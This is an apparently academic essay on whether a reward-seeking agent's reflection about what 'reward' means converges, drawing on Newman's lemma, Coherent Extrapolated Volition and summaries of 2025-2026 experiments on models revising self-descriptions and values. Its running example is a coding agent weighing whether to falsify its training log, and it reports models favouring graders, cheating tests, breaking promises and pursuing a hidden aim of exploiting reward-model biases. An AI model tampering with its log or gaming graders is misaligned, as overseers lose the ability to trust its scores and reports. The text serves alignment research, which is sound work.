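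Simplicity might help the agent choose between interpretations of "reward". Scientists prefer simple theories, and they can check whether that preference leads to good predictions. If there is a fact about what "reward" meant, simplicity might be a guide to it too. But if the agent is only deciding what to want from now on, it has no independent result to check its choice against, and the success of simple theories in physics is a poor reason to adopt a simple goal.

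Some agents might also reject the shared standards. An agent that wanted high scores could decide never to read about graders again, because reading more might change its mind. It could have considered the objection that it should learn more before committing itself, and still decided that its present goal was worth protecting.

### Reflection without an end

Perhaps the agent doesn't need a final standard. It could examine a preference whenever it had reason to doubt it, and meanwhile rely on the ones it didn't doubt. One reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* notes that human societies have never reached a final set of values, and suggests asking what process of change we would like instead of where that process should end.

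This is more attractive than demanding that the agent check every step. Suppose the agent accepted a conclusion only if ten copies of itself endorsed it after thinking for a thousand years. It could then ask why not a hundred copies, or a million years, or more copies to check the first ones. Any limit looks arbitrary, but without one the agent never reaches a conclusion.

The coding agent can't keep the question open just by declining to answer it, because it still has to act. If it can edit the log today, its present inclinations will determine whether it does. If it is still in training, the result will then change those inclinations. Editing the log may lead to a positive update, which makes the agent more likely to do it again.

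Some people who think about human values conclude that at some point we have to choose our values, not just discover them. On this view, even if we knew exactly what we would want after reflection, we would still have to decide how to respond to that fact. This may be right, but it gives no reason to expect two agents to make the same choice.

### When the order makes no difference

Rewriting theory, a field of mathematics and computer science, studies processes that transform something step by step, such as simplifying a formula. There are often several possible next steps, and we want to know whether the choice affects the final result. The mathematician Max Newman proved in 1942 that it doesn't if two conditions hold:

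1. Every sequence of steps ends.
2. Whenever two different single steps are possible, further steps can lead from both results to a common state.

The result is known as Newman's lemma. To prove it, suppose some state can lead to two different end points. Because every sequence ends, we can follow the steps from that state to a last such state, whose next states each lead to only one end point. Two of these next states must lead to different end points. But by the second condition, those two can reach a common state, so both can reach an end point of that common state. Since each leads to only one end point, they must lead to the same one, which is a contradiction.

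For a reflecting agent, a state would include its goals, its principles and the facts it knows, and a step would be a single revision. The conservative agent in the earlier toy example, which always kept the larger part of its goal, had only three facts to learn, so its revisions always ended. But its final goal depended on the order in which it learned those facts, so it must violate the second condition. Once it had narrowed its goal to the verdict, the score and the update signal, learning about the log removed the verdict, whereas learning how updates work removed the update signal, and the agent could not recover what it had dropped.

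The lemma also can't guarantee a single answer without its first condition, that reflection must eventually end. For example, an agent might waver between leaning towards the verdict and leaning towards the score. From either leaning, it can settle on that answer or switch to the other leaning. Any two single steps from the same leaning can still lead to the same answer, because an agent that has switched can switch back. But the agent may end up settling on either the verdict or the score.

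Newman's lemma concerns one starting state. If the coding agent satisfied both of the lemma's conditions, its order of reflection wouldn't matter, but two agents with different training could each satisfy them and still end up with different goals.

### Two principles that discredit each other

The following example is invented and doesn't come from the literature. The coding agent accepts two principles:

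- **Origin:** keep the candidate that explains why I came to care about reward.
- **Reasons:** keep the candidate that my stated reasons were about.

The agent can read the reasoning it wrote during training. It wrote mostly about getting its programs past the grader, quite often about full marks, and never about weight updates.

If the agent applies the origin principle first, it selects the update signal as the meaning of "reward", because updates to its weights made it care about reward. When it then asks where its stated reasons came from, it finds that the same updates produced them by strengthening whatever reasoning preceded a successful program, whether or not that reasoning described what the agent cared about. It concludes that its stated reasons are unreliable and drops the reasons principle.

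Suppose the agent applies the reasons principle first instead. It selects the verdict, then asks whether it ever had a reason to care about the origin of its concerns, and finds none. Someone may love music because a parent made them practise, but that doesn't mean they love being made to practise. The agent concludes that causes like this are irrelevant and drops the origin principle.

Both results are stable. An agent that wants the update signal and accepts only the origin principle has nothing left to revise, and the same is true of an agent that wants the verdict and accepts only the reasons principle. Each knows everything the other knows and can explain the other's mistake. The agent's revisions always end, because it has only two principles to apply, but its first step determines which of the two states it ends in.

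People may do something similar. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping either makes everything much easier, but a value dropped this way is unlikely to return.

### Weighing both principles first

The order wouldn't matter if the agent rated every candidate on both principles before it dropped either. The recorded score, for example, might do fairly well on both, because the training program calculated each update from it and the agent often wrote about full marks.

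| Candidate | Origin | Reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended success | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Verdict | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Recorded score | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Update signal | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The agent now selects the recorded score, which it wouldn't have selected by applying either principle first. This result comes from giving the principles equal weight. The agent would select the verdict if the origin principle counted for less than two thirds as much as the reasons principle, and the update signal if it counted for more than three times as much.

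Weighing the two principles removes the effect of order, but it requires a common scale, a set of weights, and an agent that knows both principles before it acts on either. An agent that adopted the origin principle long ago may already regard its stated reasons as worthless and see no point in weighing them. A rule to weigh them anyway is another meta-preference, which training might or might not have given it.

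The agent would also have to keep both principles after choosing the recorded score. If it dropped one, the order could matter again when it decided which episodes to count.

### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal to define what people want by what they would want after reflection. An AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting procedure, which the AI would use to work out what procedure people would prefer and could then replace. The AI should not begin by taking steps that are hard to reverse. The agent with two principles violates this requirement when it drops one of them.

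He uses three rough measures of how far such an estimate can be trusted. Spread is high when the result of extrapolation is random, unpredictable or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is greater when the result would be harder to explain to the person as they are now.

The agent with two principles has high spread if chance decides which one it applies first. It would have a different problem, muddle, if it always wanted whichever of the score and the verdict it didn't have. Removing muddle doesn't necessarily reduce spread, because an agent can become consistent in each of two possible futures and still want different things in them.

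When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He also thinks spread and muddle should weaken recommendations to act more than warnings against acting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies protecting the cheesecake we have.

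By this standard, the coding agent should probably not alter the log. If reflection might lead it to want either log entries or intended success, its possible objection to falsifying records counts for more than its possible wish to falsify them. The agent could therefore choose what to do here without deciding what "reward" meant. But it would first have to accept Yudkowsky's caution, and an agent that leaned strongly towards high scores might not.

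Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might lead to essentially the same place, or to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He is fairly relaxed about which happens, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. The coding agent's designers can't be so relaxed, because reflection could lead the agent to falsify its records.

### Building preferences from parts

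Stuart Armstrong developed a plan for combining a person's preferences and meta-preferences. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a method that leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI but requires people to supply the right assumptions. Armstrong thinks this process constructs a utility function rather than discovering an existing one.

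According to the summary in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI sorts preferences by level, combines those at the top, uses the result to update its procedure, and then moves down to the next level. Meta-preferences adjust the weights of the preferences below them, but a vague meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference.

This works if each meta-preference concerns only what is below it, but Armstrong recognises that some don't. A preference for simple principles is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight, while a preference for complex principles is also simple and so could undermine itself. The coding agent's two principles cause a similar problem because each is a reason to reject the other. Armstrong's method would require us to put one above the other, and the higher one would probably determine the result.

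Armstrong hopes that the remaining choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version of the method would avoid disaster. This is a more modest hope than convergence, since several utility functions could all rule out terrible outcomes and still disagree about much else.

Another difficulty is that the coding agent has to extend its preferences to situations it never met in training. *models of preferences in distant situations* discusses two ways to do this for a person. The first uses preferences that the person would form only after many steps, but an AI could influence those preferences along the way. The second projects the person's current preferences and meta-preferences into the new situation, but these may be wrong there, and the person may come to rail against their past self's preferences. For the coding agent, we could ask what it would want after a year of being able to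 edit its log, but the year might have changed it. Or we could apply the meta-preferences it had before it knew about the log, but after that year it might regard them as ignorant.

### The best case for convergence

The two-principle example assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead. A more careful agent could work out where each order of reflection leads before starting. It would see that it will end up wanting the update signal if it starts with the origin principle, and the verdict if it starts with the reasons principle. Neither principle gives any importance to which one the agent happens to think of first, so the agent has a reason to distrust both results.

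Yudkowsky suggests something like this for humanity, where the AI might survey the possible starting procedures and the stable end points they lead to, and look for one that obviously stands out as best. Two copies of the coding agent that made such a survey from the same state would find the same procedures and end points, whatever order they examined them in, and might then make the same choice.

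This seems the strongest defence of convergence, because it explains how reflection could correct its own dependence on order. But the agent has to do the survey before it drops anything, and if no end point stands out, it needs a standard for comparing them. The origin principle favours wanting the update signal, and the reasons principle favours wanting the verdict. The agent could weigh the two, with the results described above, or look for a new consideration that favours one end point.

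An agent might still have good reason to act as if reflection converges. If it does, the agent loses something by committing early, and if it doesn't, the agent can tell itself that all end points are equally good and that it loses nothing by reflecting. This argument is weak for people with firm convictions, since they could lose something they think worth fighting for. It is much stronger for an agent in an ontological crisis, which has few firm convictions to lose. The argument supports reflecting for longer, but it is not evidence that reflection will converge.

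Convergence may also be partial. The coding agent is unlikely to end up wanting incorrect programs that fail sound tests, get a low score and lead to a negative update, however it reflects, because every candidate counts against that outcome. Agents with different goals could agree on many such cases and still disagree about whether to edit the log.

### Declining to choose

The agent could try to avoid choosing among the candidates by pursuing a mixture of them. It might weight each one, perhaps by the probability that it was what the agent had wanted all along, and maximise the weighted total. Or it might imagine a spokesman for each candidate and do what the spokesmen would agree on.

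These can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the agent has a spare hour in which it can get two more programs past the grader or add three more passes to the log. If it maximises a weighted total, it spends the whole hour on the grader when the verdict's weight is above 0.6, and the whole hour on the log when the weight is below 0.6. A bargain would be more likely to divide the hour. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of what the parties gain compared with having no agreement. If x is the share of the hour spent on the grader, and neither side gets anything without an agreement, the product is

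2x × 3(1 − x)

This is largest when x is one half, so each spokesman gets half an hour. The result doesn't depend on the units in which the agent counts passes, which is an advantage over the weighted total.

The bargain depends on what happens if the spokesmen disagree. If the agent would then spend the hour on the grader as usual, the verdict's spokesman has no reason to give up any of it. The bargain also depends on how much power each spokesman has. In a common extension of Nash's solution, a spokesman with 70% of the bargaining power gets 70% of the hour.

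Under equal weights or equal power, each candidate's share depends on how the agent counts the candidates, so neither rule is clearly neutral. If the agent counts four candidates, the verdict gets a quarter. If it then splits the verdict into what the original tests would have found and what the replaced tests output, there are five candidates, and the two kinds of verdict together get two fifths.

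A bargain can also be hard to revise. Yudkowsky notes that compromise is a rule about how to make rules, and that it is almost impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to do so. For example, the score's spokesman could block any new arrangement that gave the score less. The spokesmen could bargain over their shares of power first and the hour second, but the agent would still have to decide how much power each had in the first bargain.

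## What language models do when they revise or redescribe themselves

Whether reflection leads to one answer is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to let language models revise written descriptions of themselves. None of these models was trying to work out what "reward" had meant, but the experiments give some evidence about whether a model's revisions eventually stop, whether repeated attempts lead to the same description, and how strongly a model holds on to its original description.

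### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each run started with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt and tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft and start another round, or declare that no further change would help. Runs normally had a limit of twenty rounds.

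The task had three versions. In "freedom" mode the model had no goal. In "happiness" mode it had to make itself happier, and in "improvement" mode it had to make itself better, deciding for itself what "better" meant. The instructions always made clear that stopping was acceptable. Each model did each version three times, for a total of 54 runs, and in 31 of them the model declared that it had finished.

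| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

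Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the task. That is clearly true of the two Claude models and GPT-4o. Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 fit this conclusion less well, since both always stopped when they had no goal and rarely or never stopped when asked to improve. With only three runs in each cell, the exact rates don't mean much.

The models that always stopped also rejected far more of their own drafts. Claude Opus rejected 71.6%, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. To test whether GPT-4o would stop by itself if given more than twenty rounds, Stroganov let one run continue for 101 rounds, and it still hadn't finished. Its prompt mostly stayed at around 200 to 300 words while the wording kept changing. In the fiftieth version, for example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", but the same eight sections remained.

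Gemini kept returning to self-descriptions it had already dropped. In one happiness run it first described itself as the Weaver, then switched to the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow. Later it replaced the Gardener with something else on the grounds that gardening involved too much responsibility. It returned to the Weaver twice and to the Gardener three times. The run ended with the Gardener because the limit was twenty rounds, and with a limit of nineteen it would have ended with the Weaver. This is an example of the cycling that Newman's lemma excludes by requiring every sequence of steps to end.

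### Stopping and reaching the same place

A model that stops has found a prompt it doesn't want to change. It might still have found a different one on another attempt. To check, Stroganov drew up fourteen families of value words, such as words for honesty, care or playfulness, and recorded which families appeared in each final prompt. The overlap between two prompts is then

overlap = families in both ÷ families in at least one

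Two runs of the same model had an average overlap of 0.587, compared with 0.476 for two runs of different models. If every prompt used eight families, two runs of the same model would share about 5.9 of them, and two runs of different models about 5.2. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, because shuffling the model labels on the prompts lowered the within-model overlap to 0.493 on average. But the difference is small, and two prompts that each picked eight of the fourteen families at random would already share 4.6 on average.

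Whether a model's runs stopped is a poor guide to how much their prompts overlap. GPT-5.1 had the highest overlap, 0.77, though only four of its nine runs stopped. Claude Sonnet's pared-down happiness prompts had the lowest, 0.28, though all of those runs stopped. Part of this comes from the measure, because very short prompts have room for few value words and can easily use different ones. Even so, a model can stop reliably and still say different things from run to run.

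Some runs also diverged by chance. Under the happiness instructions, Grok-4 kept its own name in two runs and renamed itself "Lumen" at the first revision in the third, although its training and task were the same in all three.

The prompts did have some values in common. Another language model labelled the values that each run's first and final prompts embraced, and clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness did too, except in GPT-4o, which expressed it in only four runs. These shared values were already in the first prompt each model adopted, so the later rounds did not make the models more alike. All six had already been trained as assistants, which may be the only reason they agreed.

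The models also removed some of this shared vocabulary. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet cut one happiness prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed the words for helpfulness, but a model that thinks together with people may still be helping them, so counting words can't settle whether it had given up the value.

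Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without a system prompt or rounds of revision. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to the other models' answers. The comparison is coarse, because the margins ranged from only 0.17 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for Grok-4 and most answers mentioned eleven to thirteen of the fourteen families. It suggests that the models were mostly writing down values they already had. But it can't show which part of training those values came from, because the models had already been through all of their training when they gave the direct answers.

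A model's behavior may also differ from what its prompt describes. Stroganov took a sample of revisions from the improvement runs, generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts, and had the model judge which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of twenty comparisons, taken from across its 101 rounds. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the old prompt eight times and the new one three times. Claude Opus preferred the new one in seven of ten comparisons, but five of those seven compared its first prompt with no prompt at all. So a long series of revisions may have changed almost nothing about what the model does, even though it thought each one was an improvement.

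A more basic difference from the coding agent's case is that rewriting a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the same trained network wrote and judged every draft. An agent that edited its weights could change how it judges the next edit, and might drift much further. The models also differ in their size, their data and the hidden instructions their companies give them, so we can't attribute the differences in the table to the order of their training. No run varied which facts a model learned first, so the study doesn't test whether the order of reflection matters.

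### Whether models keep the description they are given

Another experiment in 2026 gave models a choice closer to Gandhi's pill. Researchers gave a model a system prompt describing what it was, and told it that they might replace that description with another. The model then rated each possible replacement on a five-point scale, with its current description included among the options. The descriptions had neutral labels and came in random order.

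Six of them drew the boundary of the self differently. The self could be this one conversation, the trained weights, all the copies running at the same time, the whole family of versions, a stable character, or the model together with its memory, tools and social surroundings. A seventh gave only a name and the description "AI assistant". These boundaries matter for how many copies' rewards an agent would count as its own.

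When the thirteen models already had one of the six fuller descriptions, they gave it an average rating of 4.49 to 4.96 out of 5, depending on the description, and made it their first choice 75% to 96% of the time. Models with the bare description wanted to replace it 84% of the time, and when they did, eleven of the thirteen preferred the stable character over the other options.

Models given the bare description rated being a single conversation as the least attractive option. But models that started with the single-conversation description rated it 4.95, almost the same rating that models given the stable-character description gave theirs. Models with little to start from tended to agree with each other, while models that already had a definite description tended to keep it. The weights were the same in each case, and the only difference was a page of text the model had read first.

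Models varied in how far the starting description swayed them. It explained between 15% and 55% of the variation in a model's ratings, while the general appeal of the description on offer explained between 22% and 55%. At one extreme, Grok 4.1 defended almost any description it was assigned, although from the bare description it rated the stable character 4.82 and the single conversation 1.18. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the other direction, because it never chose to keep its assigned identity when told that it was all its running copies together. The researchers guess that its developers had trained it against certain personas that spread between conversations, and that this training also led it to reject the broader idea.

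A version of the experiment with fifteen models tested whether coherence affected how they rated descriptions of the self. The models rated a description of the self as the weights, a paraphrase of it, and a copy with planted contradictions, such as claims that every instance is fully the model and that every instance is a completely separate entity. On a scale from −2 to 2, excluding the ratings models gave to their own description, the original scored 0.59, the paraphrase 0.58 and the contradictory copy −1.72. The models evidently responded to the descriptions' meaning rather than their wording.

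This seems to favor convergence, since it would remove incoherent self-descriptions wherever an agent started. But a follow-up experiment found that models tolerate contradictions much more in their *own* description. It ran 4,200 trials on five models, using contradictory versions of all six boundaries and twelve mixtures of coherent and contradictory options. Every coherent description still had a higher average than its contradictory version. Yet when the model started with a contradictory description, that description ranked first on average in 36 of 48 set-ups and second in the other twelve.

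GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this, because in every set-up they preferred the description they had been given. GPT-4o seldom noticed the contradictions. Grok 4.3 found contradictions in the alternatives but, in the same answer, called its own contradictory description consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and often moved away from the description it had been given. Sometimes, though, it excused contradictions in its own description, but not in the alternatives, by deciding that they were productive or that somebody had planted them and it could ignore them.

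These results show that a model can be good at spotting incoherence and still fail to apply that standard to itself. An agent that had settled on an incoherent idea of its reward might likewise see nothing wrong with it. The results don't show that the models would lose money to a money pump, because a money pump exploits circular preferences, not contradictions in a self-description.

We should be careful about calling any of this reflection, however. Developers train models to follow their system prompts, so a model that rates its current prompt highly may just be obeying it. Grok 4.3 often gave the match with its system prompt as its reason. The models also only stated preferences, in a single answer, and no one measured whether a model that called itself one conversation then acted as if it cared less about other copies.

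### Which stage of training sets a model's values

The best evidence about training history comes from experiments that start with the same model and change one thing. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They followed the two training stages that usually come after a model has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better.

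At many points along the way, they asked each model 550 questions about contested matters such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. They define a model's "values" as the proportion of its answers in each category.

The choice of example answers strongly affected the opinions the models expressed. One small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, became much more neutral about immigration. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, hardly became more neutral, and its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the most common stance in the training data, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of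 the Alpaca ones were supportive. People built both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration.

Preference optimisation on two standard sets of answer pairs did much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it, because some shifts were as large as 0.27. By their account, the better and worse answers in these pairs usually take the same position and differ mainly in style or length, so the training contains little that could move a model from one position to another.

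The coding agent is in a similar situation on ordinary tasks, where the verdict, the recorded score and the update signal agree. If it began reinforcement learning already inclined towards one of them, those tasks would give it little reason to change.

A further test used 9,453 new pairs, in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, to see what a clear difference would do. This time the result depended on which of three training algorithms was used. PPO, which includes a penalty for departing from the earlier model, barely changed the small Llama model's stance on immigration, whichever answer was marked as better. DPO, which trains on the pairs directly, raised the probability of support by 0.53 when support was marked as better. When opposition was marked as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward it, because the model's initial probability of opposing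 was low. SimPO raised the probability of support by 0.15.

So training the same starting model on different data can give it different values, and the same data can have different effects depending on the algorithm or the model's existing tendencies. This is path dependence in the sense that the outcome depends on training history, and the evidence for it is much cleaner than a comparison between Claude and GPT-4o. It doesn't quite show that the order of training matters, because testing that would require running the two stages in reverse. The models also didn't reflect on their stances, so we can't tell whether doing so would have brought them closer together or pushed them further apart.

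Reinforcement learning can change a model's motives. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, o3 became far more responsive to its grader during reinforcement learning. That training rewarded success at tasks instead of comparing similar answers, and paying attention to the grader may have helped o3 succeed.

### Teaching a model about its grader

A direct test of the coding agent's problem would start with a model that wants reward but has only a vague idea of what reward is. Researchers would teach the model about its grader, its log and the updates to its weights, then give it tasks where pursuing one of these would lead to different behaviour from pursuing another. No one seems to have published such a test. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closest, because it changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

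Training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts gave the model its new beliefs. Stating the beliefs in a prompt would have been easier, but OpenAI notes in its summary of the work that models can reject claims made in prompts. Some models did recognize that such prompts were contrived. One chose what users wanted and explained that the graders would reward that choice.

Telling the model only what the grader wants also proved misleading. In an early trial, they used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law favoured a certain way of writing lists in code. The model reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law, and wrote its lists that way. A model might likewise do what the grader wants because it assumes that users want the same. So in the main experiment the grader always wants the opposite of what another party wants, and the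 measure compares two copies of the model that have read opposite versions:

gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other party favours it

On the task that o3 could finish only by breaking a promise, the gap is 16 percentage points for the early version and 78 for the late one.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, using trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks in code. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for versions that had learned to cheat on tests.

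Both sets of documents about honesty made the early version of o3 break its promise much less often than it had before reading either, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. The difference between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The more important limit for the coding agent is that a model would show the same gap whether it wanted the verdict, the recorded score or the update signal. Højmark and colleagues expect capable models to have a clear concept of the grader because the grader assigns their reward. That may well be right, but it treats the grader and the score as one thing, and the agent's difficulty begins when it learns that they are separate.

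Other experiments with invented documents don't answer this question either. In one, researchers taught a model that the systems scoring it had certain biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. Its hidden aim was to do whatever those systems rated highly, even when it knew the rating was a mistake. The model was therefore pursuing the verdict rather than intended success, but only because the researchers chose that aim for it. Anthropic has also trained models on documents describing a Claude that often games its reward or one that never does. Those documents describe Claude's behavior but not how its reward is computed.

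The missing test could adapt the method of two opposed sets of documents. One copy of a reward-seeking model might read that graders prefer single quotation marks but that a fault in the log records higher scores for double ones. Another copy would read the reverse. A model that sought good verdicts would use the marks the graders prefer, while one that sought high recorded scores would use the marks the log favors. The documents would also have to specify whether the training program reads the faulty log, since otherwise the model might choose based on how it expects training to update it.

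Researchers could then test whether the order of reflection matters by giving two copies of a model the same documents in opposite orders, so that one learned about the log first and the other learned about updates first. If the copies later pursued different things, the order would have mattered. But a model may remember best what it read last, so the researchers would have to make sure both copies ended up knowing the same facts.
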